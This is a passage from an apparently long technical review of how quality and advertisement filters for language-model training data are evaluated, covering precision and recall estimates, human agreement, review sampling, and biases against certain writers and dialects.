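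| cc12 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.6 |

Since so little of the text was high quality, Wu and colleagues judged it reasonable to discard all the advertisements.

The reviewers also found that 12.6% of the advertising was duplicated, compared with 2.4% of the high-quality text. Treating this difference as evidence that the classifier had found junk is partly circular, because Inspur had found its examples of advertisements by looking for near-copies. The percentages may also be too low. If the reviewers counted a text as duplicated only when both copies were in their sample, they would have missed most duplicates in a corpus of this size.

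### How much good text the advertisement label cost

The 1.6% is a false-omission rate. Wu and colleagues published enough other figures to turn it into a rough estimate of recall.

Half of 2 terabytes is about 1,000 gigabytes of advertisements, and 1.6% of that is 16 gigabytes. If all 4,200 gigabytes of Common Crawl text that they kept is good, the share of good text lost under the advertisement label is

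$$\frac{16}{4{,}200 + 16} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Put the other way, the label left recall at about 99.6%.

This estimate assumes that all the advertisements came from Common Crawl, which is probably close to the truth, and that the 12 published nodes are typical of all 36 and held similar amounts of advertising. If the percentages refer to numbers of articles rather than gigabytes, it also assumes that the good articles were about as long as the rest. The least plausible assumption is that everything kept was good. The reviewers checked the high-quality text for duplicates, but Wu and colleagues do not report how much of it the reviewers would have called high quality.

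The result does not change much if these assumptions are wrong. If only half of the kept text is good, the loss rises to 0.8%. If every node had been as bad as cc04, the worst one, the loss would be about 66 gigabytes, or 1.5%. If both were true, it would be 3%.

The 1.6% rate is also far below what random discarding would have produced. If all the kept text was good, then roughly 70% of the classifier's input was good, and so about 70% of the text discarded at random would have been good too. By the reviewers' standard, the classifier was very good at keeping ordinary articles out of the advertisement class.

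The other terabyte is the real uncertainty. Wu and colleagues report no review of the text that the classifier discarded as low quality. Staff did look through sentences with that label during training, but Inspur does not say how many turned out to be good. This class may well have had a higher error rate. Its examples came partly from high perplexity, which Facebook's developers had also found in some good writing. The total loss therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody published:

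| Share of the low-quality text that was good (assumed) | Good text lost, including advertisements (GB) | Share of all good text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 116 | 2.7% |
| 30% | 316 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 516 | 10.9% |

The reviewers had examined the removal of advertisements, which may have been the safest part of the pipeline. Other steps removed 6 terabytes, and those losses could matter even more. Part of this was duplicated text, and removing it does little harm. But if only 5% was good text that survived nowhere else, the loss would be 300 gigabytes, nearly nineteen times the amount of good text removed with the advertisements. A loss on that scale is quite possible, because one blacklisted word was enough to delete an article.

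### One unusual node

One node, cc04, accounts for a third of the high-quality text in the published averages. About 6.5% of that node's advertising was high quality, four times the mean. Without cc04, the two averages fall to 1.1% and 1.2%. The median for all 12 nodes is about 1%.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the cc04 result, because the second sample from cc04 gave almost the same figure as the first. Wu and colleagues do not give the sample sizes, but if each sample had 1,000 items, the measured rate would typically differ from a true rate of 1.6% by about 0.4 percentage points. That is enough to explain the difference between the two cc01 results, but far too little to explain the cc04 result.

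So the nodes probably held different kinds of text, and the classifier made more mistakes on the text on cc04. That text could have come from a particular site or one of the public datasets, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss it. If they had identified what the good pages there had in common, they could have restored that kind of page and still discarded the rest. The published nodes are the first 12 by number, which suggests that nobody selected them for their results, but the other 24 could still include more like cc04.

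### Whether the reviewers agreed

Wu and colleagues took the similar averages, 1.59% and 1.62%, as a sign that the reviewers judged the data consistently. The averages suggest that the two groups were about equally strict, but they cannot show that two reviewers would pick the same pages, because no two reviewers read the same sample.

Suppose two people read the same 1,000 advertisements and each marks 16 as high quality, but they choose entirely different ones. Both report a rate of 1.6%. They agree on 968 advertisements, which both reject, but disagree about every one that either marked as high quality.

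Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here $p_o$ is 0.968. Two people who each mark 1.6% of pages at random would agree on $0.016^2 + 0.984^2 \approx 0.9685$ of them, so kappa is just below zero.

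In *Bootstrapping a Sentence-Level Corpus Quality Classifier for Web Text using Active Learning*, Bley, Eckart and Schröder (2025) independently marked the same German web sentences for defects such as bad grammar, broken punctuation and leftover code. On the first 460 sentences, their kappa was only 0.54. After they discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and labelled the sentences again, it rose to 0.74. Part of that rise could have come from discussing the same sentences, but they also reached 0.71 at the first attempt on 600 new ones, so the clearer guidelines probably helped.

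Bley and colleagues arguably had an easier task than Inspur's reviewers. They were looking for visible defects and would have counted a well-written advertisement as clean. Inspur's reviewers had to decide whether a promotional article contained enough knowledge to be worth keeping, which takes more judgement. Wu and colleagues publish no guidelines for that decision and no examples of what the reviewers wanted to keep.

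Corpus builders had worried about this for years. Schaefer, Barbaresi and Bildhauer (2013), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Hazy*, studied how much web corpus designers agree when they rate the quality of a text. In their own corpora, they attached quality scores to documents instead of deleting the low-scoring ones, so anyone who later disagreed with a score could still use the text.

Poor agreement between Inspur's reviewers would not change the estimate of the loss much. If two reviewers had each marked a different 1.6%, counting every page either liked would give 3.2%, or about 32 gigabytes. Agreement would matter far more if Inspur had used the reviewers' choices to decide which pages to recall or to train the next classifier.

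### No test of the effect on the model

The reviewers checked the removed text because advertisements might be useful, but they looked only for high-quality text among the advertisements. A reviewer following the three labels would presumably have left a clear, complete and informative advertisement in the advertisement class. The low percentages therefore show that few ordinary articles had been misclassified as advertisements. Reading samples can't show whether a model benefits from training on advertisements.

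Filtering out advertisements might affect what a model learns, because they name products, describe what they do and show how people write to persuade. Inspur tested Yuan 1.0 on sorting app descriptions into 118 categories, and the prompt that worked best introduced each description as an advertisement. The version with 13 billion parameters got 37.9% right without any examples, compared with 27.7% for the previous best system. The model could therefore still handle some promotional text after the filtering, but nobody knows whether it would have done better or worse with the advertisements left in.

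Wu and colleagues did not run an ablation to measure the advertisement filter's effect on the model. They instead compared Yuan 1.0 with other developers' models, and it did well. On a set of Chinese factual questions, it gave exactly the right answer 30.6% of the time, against 5.1% for PanGu-α. However, Yuan 1.0 was also trained on a different corpus with about five times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead came from the filter.

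There is even less evidence on behaviour. Wu and colleagues asked people to tell 24 texts by Yuan 1.0 from human writing, and the 83 who returned valid questionnaires were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They also noticed that the model continued a strongly worded prompt in the same direction, and that it began to repeat itself in articles of more than 1,000 characters. They did not test whether it produced sales talk, the behaviour one would most expect an advertisement filter to change.

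*Yuan 2.0-M32* (2024), on a later model in the series, reports that its training data includes Common Crawl text filtered for Yuan 1.0. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a fastText classifier with advertising as one of many subject labels. It also describes reducing the share of advertising, whereas in 2021 the developers had discarded all the advertising they found. Other developers kept a dedicated filter, such as the BERT advertisement classifier in *WanJuan-CC* (2024).

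## Later advertisement classifiers and human checks, 2024–2026

In 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory applied a separate advertisement label to English text. Its corpus, *WanJuan-CC*, began with about 68 billion English documents from Common Crawl. Hand-written rules, deduplication and filters for toxic and pornographic text reduced these to 2.22 trillion tokens. Two BERT classifiers then scored every page, one for advertising and one for fluency, and the laboratory used the scores to select 1 trillion tokens.

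Inspur's earlier classifier for Yuan 1.0 gave each text one of three labels. Separate scores for advertising and fluency allow a page to be rejected on either one, so a filter can remove a polished sales pitch as well as a garbled article.

Human annotators labelled the training pages, whereas Inspur had mostly found its advertisements by counting near-copies. The annotators followed a detailed guide to mark each page as an advertisement or not. For fluency, they filled in a questionnaire about consistency, noise, grammar and information value, and the scores were combined to decide whether a page counted as fluent. Information value isn't ordinarily part of fluency, so a smoothly written page with no useful information could fail the fluency test.

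It is hard to tell how well either classifier worked. The laboratory set aside test pages for both, but the paper gives no scores on them and does not state how many pages the annotators labelled.

The laboratory compared whole corpora and did not run an ablation of the advertisement filter. It trained models of 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of either WanJuan-CC or RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier. The WanJuan-CC model did better on four of six tests, including LAMBADA (62.2% against 58.7%). It did worse on the other two, including HellaSwag (58.1% against 60.7%), where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The paper describes the two classifiers as key to the corpus's quality. They may have been, but this comparison can't isolate their effect because the corpora differ in many other ways. For instance, WanJuan-CC's deduplication removed 90.2%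 of documents, while RefinedWeb's removed about half.

The laboratory took the same approach for its language model InternLM2, which learned mostly from Chinese and English web pages. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), it used two classifiers because marketing text tends to be repetitive and carries little information, while lists of article summaries or product descriptions become hard to read once software has extracted the plain text.

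### Articles that contain advertising

Many web pages contain some advertising but are not themselves advertisements. InternLM2's annotators had to mark any page containing advertising as low quality, even if only part of the page was promotional. A long, useful article on choosing a mattress would therefore get the same label as a page of nothing but special offers if it included one line with a discount code.

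This rule is easy to apply consistently, and it removes the most promotional text. It could also discard a lot of good writing, because much of the good writing on the web exists to attract visitors to something for sale. Text extraction strips out many of the advertisements around an article, but not a promotional sentence in the middle of it.

NVIDIA's *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used grades instead of a yes-or-no label. The researchers had a language model with 340 billion parameters grade a million texts from 0 to 5 for advertising, writing quality, information and educational value, then trained fastText classifiers to predict the grades. A high advertisement grade means that a text contains little advertising, so a filter that discards high-scoring texts will keep the advertisements.

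The grading instructions are a little muddled. The model starts at 0 and adds a point for each condition that a text meets. The first point is for minimal promotion that does not distract, the third for mostly neutral text with slight marketing-like language, and the fifth for no detectable promotion. Minimal promotion sounds less promotional than slight marketing language but ranks lower on the scale. Diao and colleagues don't report checking the grades against human judgement.

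They also used the grades to filter whole clusters of pages rather than single pages. They sorted the pages into 1,000 clusters of similar content and dropped every cluster that scored below 3, which left 240. This method could therefore keep some sales pages and discard some good articles, depending on which pages they were grouped with. Their experiments compared different mixtures of the remaining clusters, but none tested the effect of leaving out the advertisement grade.

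A third approach is to delete the promotional lines and keep the rest of the article. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) applied this to FineWeb, an English corpus already cleaned with hand-written rules. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each line of 20,000 documents either as clean or with a short description of what was wrong with it. It received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time so that it could judge each line in context.

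The model generated 547 descriptive labels, 142 of which it used only once. Many of the lines with these single-use labels looked fine, so Henriksson and colleagues reclassified all 142 lines as clean. They also checked samples of lines with the other labels and dropped the labels that the model had mostly given to good lines. With help from another OpenAI model, they grouped the remaining labels into eight categories of low-quality line, plus a clean category.

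They then trained a classifier on these labels using DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives the size of each category and the classifier's results on lines not used in training.

| Category | Share of the 328,472 lines | Classifier chose this category | Classifier called the line clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.2% | 91% | 91% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.0% | 58% | 28% |
| References and citations | 2.7% | 78% | 14% |
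| Promotion and spam | 2.2% | 55% | 25% |
| Contact details | 1.2% | 65% | 18% |
| Navigation | 1.0% | 48% | 26% |
| Technical metadata | 1.0% | 58% | 25% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.9% | 66% | 23% |
| Offensive content | 0.7% | 54% | 39% |

The classifier labelled a quarter of the promotional lines as clean, but only 14% of references, probably because citations have a recognisable format while sales pitches often resemble ordinary sentences. The classifier also processed each line without the surrounding lines, although GPT-4o mini had received them.

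Two people checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 726 lines from 50 documents. Cohen's kappa with the model was 0.79 for one person and 0.60 for the other. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because both people saw the model's label before deciding whether they agreed with it.

Henriksson and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on the original 10 billion tokens and on two cleaned versions. For one version, they removed the 8% of lines that the classifier rated more likely to be junk than clean. For the other, they removed the 25% of lines that it gave less than a 90% chance of being clean. GPT-4o mini had labelled only about 14% of lines low quality, so by its standard at least two-fifths of the lines removed for the stricter version must have been clean.

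Models trained on either cleaned version still scored higher on HellaSwag than those trained on the original data, averaged over five training runs each. They matched the original data's best score about 6,000 steps earlier, which saved roughly a third of the training time. The paper reports a final gain of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this must be an error. The models trained on cleaned data scored about 0.31, so a gain of 0.1 would put the original model at 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The plotted scores suggest a gain nearer to 0.01.

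The improvement seems real, though small. It may be specific to HellaSwag, because HellaSwag consists of ordinary prose and the filter removed citations, code and phone numbers. It is also weak evidence about the effect of removing advertising, because promotional lines made up only about a sixth of the low-quality lines and Henriksson and colleagues never removed them separately.

Line-level filters can be trained without labels from a large model. Bley and colleagues trained a sentence-level classifier on only 498 labelled examples using active learning, which selects the most informative examples for people to label.

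### Models trained on promotional text

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) studied how promotional text affects a model by training one on little else. They did the same for other registers, the linguists' term for kinds of text such as news, instructions or song lyrics. They took English web text that a classifier had already sorted by register and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, for up to 100 billion tokens. They chose a corpus with little cleaning because ordinary filters might have removed more of some registers than others.

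Their category for promotional text, "informational persuasion", covers advertisements and commercial sites. The model trained on it, the one trained on lyrics and the one trained on machine-translated text had the three lowest average scores across nine benchmarks. All three did worse than random guessing on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

The rest of the ranking didn't follow ordinary ideas of quality. Training on news articles produced one of the weaker models, although most designers of quality filters would want to keep journalism. Opinionated text produced the fourth-best model, ahead of the broad informational category that includes wikis. Opinionated text includes reviews, some of which an advertisement classifier might well discard for praising products.

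Myntti and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, so small differences between the models are uncertain. The model trained on a random sample of the whole corpus, including promotional pages, did better than any model trained on just one of the nine main registers. A poor score for a model trained only on advertisements therefore does not show that a few advertisements in a mixture do harm. The models trained on the best mixtures, which combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, did better than those trained on the random sample or FineWeb. These mixtures had no dedicated share of promotional text, but they also left out lyrics, machine translation and forum discussions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the absence of advertising.

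The benchmarks measured reasoning and knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions. Nobody checked whether the model trained on advertisements promoted products in its output, though it probably did.

There appears to be no direct evidence that removing advertisements from a normal training mix changes what a model writes. None of the projects described so far trained two models that differed only in an advertisement filter and then compared their writing. A fairly simple test would be to train one model on a corpus with its advertisements and another on the same corpus with other pages in their place, ask both for product advice, and have people count the unprompted recommendations without knowing which model wrote which answer.

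Base models are quite likely to show an effect, since they tend to reproduce the mix of text they learned from, but the effect might not last through the later training that turns them into assistants.

### Checking a filter against human labels

While training experiments test a filter's effects, human labels test whether it removes what its developers meant it to remove. Studies of this kind often report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

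$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

It is high only if both are high, and it is 0 if the filter finds no good pages at all.

Daðason and Loftsson (2024), in *Text Filtering Classifiers for Medium-Resource Languages*, built a test set called TQ-IS from 2,000 Icelandic web documents. They marked each low-quality passage by hand and assigned it to one of 13 types, such as foreign-language text, broken characters or leftover menus. A document counted as low quality if these passages made up at least a third of it, and as high quality if they made up at most a tenth.

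These two limits offer a way to handle mixed pages, because a good article with one bad line still counts as good. But Daðason and Loftsson included only clear-cut examples. 93% of the high-quality documents had no bad passages, and in 80% of the low-quality ones, bad passages covered at least 90% of the text. Advertising is not among the 13 types, so a well-written advertisement would pass as high quality.

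They tested three classifiers on this set. A small transformer trained on the human labels scored an F1 of 99.01%, which is consistent with two mistakes in the 200 test documents. A perplexity filter, similar to the one Facebook built in 2019, scored 94.48%. A classifier trained to tell curated text from web text, as GPT-3's filter did, scored 93.40%. All three would probably do worse on a real crawl, where many documents are borderline.

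The Arabic project described in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* used a much smaller but more realistic sample. Annotators independently labelled 100 pages as high or low quality, and each page received the majority label. Half of the pages were Common Crawl's own plain text, which includes menus and other clutter. The other half had gone through Trafilatura, an extractor that keeps mainly the article.

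The developers compared three fastText classifiers. Classifier A learned from Wikipedia as its only example of good text, and classifier B also had news articles and another curated Arabic collection. Classifier C had Wikipedia and FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. Their unwanted examples also differed. The paper reports accuracy and F1, and because the samples are so small, these are enough to work out how many good pages each classifier found:

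| Classifier | Text | Accuracy | F1 | Good pages found | Bad pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common Crawl | 94% | 0% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 47 |
| B | Common Crawl | 92% | 0% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 47 |
| C | Common Crawl | 56% | 21% | 3 of 3 | 22 of 47 |
| A | Trafilatura | 58% | 16% | 2 of 23 | 0 of 27 |
| B | Trafilatura | 70% | 55% | 9 of 23 | 1 of 27 |
| C | Trafilatura | 92% | 92% | 22 of 23 | 3 of 27 |

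On Common Crawl's text, classifier A was right 94% of the time because it rejected everything and only three pages were good. Classifier C had by far the lowest accuracy but was the only one to find any of the good pages. Accuracy is nearly useless when good pages are this rare. On Trafilatura's text, where almost half of the pages were good, classifier C had the highest accuracy and F1.

The developers then filtered their corpus with classifier C and trained a model of 1.23 billion parameters on the result. The average score over ten Arabic tests rose from 34.03% to 34.29%. Scores for repeated runs on their final dataset varied by about 0.35 points, so this 0.26-point gain could be due to chance. They did not train models on text filtered by the other two classifiers, so it is unknown whether agreement with people made any difference.

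### Whether people can pick useful training text

*DataComp-LM* compared a range of filters with human ratings. Three people rated 499 documents, and the developers measured how well each filter's scores matched the ratings. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 50% if the scores were random.

The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models agreed with human judgments about equally, each with a ROC-AUC of about 73%. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a page is suitable for training, agreed with people more, at about 82%. But the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5% on the project's core benchmarks, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31%. The developers concluded that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents.

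The human ratings were noisy. All three people agreed on only 281 of the documents, and agreement between any two averaged 71%. If each person had called half of the documents good, chance would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.42. This noise could hide a modest link between the ratings and usefulness, but it does not easily explain why AskLLM did worse, especially since the developers also found no correlation on most tasks when they used only the unanimous ratings.

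The Icelandic results are consistent with this. Daðason and Loftsson also trained small language models on curated text combined with filtered web text. The classifier trained on human labels had agreed with human judgments much more closely than the perplexity filter, yet the resulting models differed by no more than 0.04 points on any of three Icelandic tests.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that agreement with human judgements does not necessarily predict how efficiently a model learns. Beam's developers therefore tested their candidate classifiers against human judgements and in training runs, treating the training runs as the main evidence. Both tests ranked the classifiers in the same order. Agreement with human judgements may be a fair guide within one project, where the candidates have similar aims, but a poor one for comparing very different kinds of filter.

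InternLM2's developers trained quality classifiers on about 50,000 labelled samples to filter computer code. They found that the classifiers' agreement with human judgements varied between programming languages, so they used them only for the languages where agreement was good.

Human review therefore can't replace an ablation, but it can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a benchmark average. For example, someone who reads a few hundred discarded pages will probably notice if an advertisement filter is removing medical leaflets.

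### How to review discarded pages

A review should start with a random sample from each of several score bands. Most of the mistakes are likely to be among pages that only just failed, but most of the discarded pages may have very low scores, so a plain random sample could contain few doubtful cases. Beam's developers took a similar approach when choosing documents to label, balancing them by format, topic and a rough quality score. Sampling by format and topic also helps to find local failures like the one Wu and colleagues found in the data on one computer in 2021.

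Suppose reviewers read 300 discarded pages from each of three bands:

| Score band | Share of all discarded pages | Good pages found in 300 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10% | 60 | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 15 | 5% |
| Lowest | 60% | 3 | 1% |

Simply adding up the good pages gives 78 out of 900, or 8.7%. This is far too high, because a third of the sample comes from a band that holds only a tenth of the discarded pages. The right estimate weights each band's rate $p_h$ by its share $W_h$:

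$$F = \sum_h W_h\, p_h = 0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 4.1\%.$$

With $n_h$ pages read in each band, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} \approx 0.56\%.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the false-omission rate is probably between 3.0% and 5.2%. Lowering the threshold to readmit the top band would recover nearly half of the lost good pages, but would also let in four bad pages for each good one.

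Two people should independently judge the same pages using written guidelines, rather than judge separate samples as at Inspur. Agreement matters most when good pages are rare. If 1% of the discarded pages are good and a reviewer mistakes another 1% for good, the measured rate will be double the true one. A second opinion on every page that either person marks as good would catch many of these mistakes.

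It also helps to mix in pages that the filter kept, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The reviewers then can't lean towards the filter's decision, as people may have done when they checked GPT-4o mini's labels. The kept pages also provide an estimate of precision, which is needed to calculate recall. For an advertisement filter, the reviewers should record separately whether a page is promotional and whether it is informative, so that they can report useful advertisements.

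Finally, a sample with no good pages in it does not prove that the filter discarded none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in 300 independent draws is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening comes from

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

If a sample of 300 pages contains no good ones, the rate of good pages could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ pages, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 pages with no good ones.

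When a filter discards most pages, it can lose many good ones even if they make up only 1% of the discards. A filter that keeps 2% of a billion pages with 80% precision has 16 million good pages. If up to 1% of the discarded pages are good, it may have lost another 9.8 million. Recall could then be as low as 62%, even though the reviewers found no errors among the discarded pages they checked.

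## Whose pages quality classifiers remove, 2022–2026

Reading a sample of discarded pages shows roughly how many good ones a filter removes, but not whether it removes good pages by some kinds of writers more often than those by others, because a web crawl records almost nothing about who wrote its pages. From 2022, researchers studied this by running the filters on text whose writers they knew something about.

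### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues collected 910,000 school newspaper articles that 1,410 American high schools had published online between 2010 and 2019. They used school newspapers because a school's address can be matched to US census data on the surrounding area.

They then rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description. The positive examples were 240 million words, split equally among Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. The negative examples were 240 million words of raw Common Crawl. The classifier labelled 91.7% of held-out examples correctly.

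Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each newspaper and ran a regression on 968 schools. This estimates how the score varies with one feature of a school or its area when the others stay the same. The significant results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Wholly urban county instead of wholly rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
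| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12.6 points between two otherwise similar schools, one in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and the other in a wholly rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Under GPT-3's random keep rule, raising a page's score by that much, from 0.30 to 0.426, roughly doubles its chance of being kept, from about 0.8% to 1.7%.

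These features together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter probably explains some of the rest. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles twice as long scored 9 points higher, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The regression on schools did not include subject matter, so newspapers in richer areas may score higher partly because they print more about national politics.

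The sample is not representative either. It includes only schools that used one website template, so it probably leaves out the poorest schools and some of the richest. Gururangan and colleagues expect that adding these schools would extend the trend, but could not test this.

### Scores against other standards of quality

A developer might accept the gap between schools if the filter were only selecting better writing, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other measures of quality.

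The first was factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that means the share of articles that pass differs between the two groups by at most about two percentage points at any threshold.

They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 points above those on the baseline question. Essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences, scored close to the bottom.

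The last comparison used Pulitzer Prize-winning books. The poetry and plays scored lower than the non-fiction and novels, and even scored lower than fan fiction.

Examiners and prize juries have their own biases, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, so a filter is not necessarily wrong when its scores differ from their judgments. But the results are more simply explained if the classifier measures resemblance to the subjects and forms in its reference set. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any choice of training text favours some people's language over others', and that developers should at least document the choice.

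### What people say about themselves

The school newspaper study covered one narrow kind of text and one filter. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator. They used these "about" pages to work out whether the creator was a person or an organisation, what the site was about, and where it came from. To find occupations and other social roles, they trained a model related to BERT to recognise statements such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother".

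They ran the filters on another page from each site, chosen at random. Four of the filters were classifiers trained on the same negative examples but different reference sets. The others were a Wikipedia perplexity filter like Facebook's, a set of hand-written rules, and four tools for detecting English.

For each classifier and the perplexity filter, Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated every group alike, each figure in this table would be about 10%:

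| Filter | Topic most kept | Topic most removed | Role most kept | Role most removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as in GPT-3) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links (as in the Pile) | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (as in Llama) | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
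| Wikipedia articles | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewellery designer, 17% |

The developers may have wanted some of these removals. Home inspectors, estate agents and cleaning companies write web pages largely to sell their services, so a filter meant to remove advertising should remove many of those pages. That doesn't explain the removal of pages by quilters and bloggers. The Wikipedia classifier also removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the rate expected if it removed pages evenly across groups.

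All five filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Organisations scored lower than individuals, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to score higher because they can pay for editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many were about products. In a regression that included topic, region and type of creator, many topics had a stronger effect on the quality classifiers' scores than a site's region or creator did.

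Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, a language-identification tool, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of the difference, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about product quality and equipment, which scored badly everywhere. But the language-identification tools gave Asian pages lower scores even with topic held constant. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. A country's scores had no significant link to its economic output.

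### Why filters with different reference sets disagree

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for pretraining data, so in practice the reference set supplies one. With equal amounts of reference text and raw crawl to learn from, an ideal classifier would give a page $x$ a score $s$ such that

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

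where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of that text in the reference set and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ is its probability in the crawl. A real classifier that only counts words is a rough approximation of this.

The topics a quality classifier favours depend on its reference set. Classifiers trained on OpenWebText or on the pages Wikipedia cites favour news, because the sites with the most pages in OpenWebText include the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, and Wikipedia's editors often cite news reports. A classifier trained on Wikipedia's own articles favours science, films and music, which many of those articles cover.

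The perplexity filter is also trained on Wikipedia, but it measures only how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia, while the classifier also considers how common the wording is in the crawl. A cleaning company's page in plain, complete sentences may be predictable enough to pass the perplexity filter, yet it can fail the classifier because its wording is much more common in the crawl than in Wikipedia. A list of dresses and sizes is hard to predict, so it does badly on perplexity.

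Lucy and colleagues found that the two Wikipedia filters ranked the 50 topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to that of fastText's English detector, with a correlation of 0.86. The perplexity filter may largely be measuring whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences.

### African American Language

Neither study looked at dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. Its grammar allows, for example, "he be driving" for a habitual action and "he at home" without "is".

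Researchers searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, using a classifier that others had built from tweets. It labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, so the educational filter cut the share to about a thirtieth.

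These figures are less reliable than they look. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier assigned a 50–60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those to which it assigned more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought 51% of the texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media to sell things.

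Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of texts that the tweet classifier had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety normally used in newspapers and on Wikipedia. The filters included quality classifiers, a language detector and a toxicity classifier. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average.

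This is evidence of a slant, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, it used texts the tweet classifier was at least 80% sure about. If these texts resembled those in C4, around seven in ten had no recognisable features of the dialect, so the filters may have been reacting partly to lists of rappers' names. Second, the African American texts were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that a GPT-3-style filter gives shorter articles lower scores.

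Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set. This is surprising, since Ziems and colleagues expect a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia to keep mainly Standard American English. Deas and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible reason is that Wikipedia has many articles about rappers and their albums, so a classifier trained on it scores lists of their names highly. Lucy and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier also favoured pages about music.

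Adding more text in a dialect does not necessarily help its speakers. Deas and colleagues warn that adding lyrics, imitations and stereotypes could teach a model a caricature.

### Rules without a quality classifier

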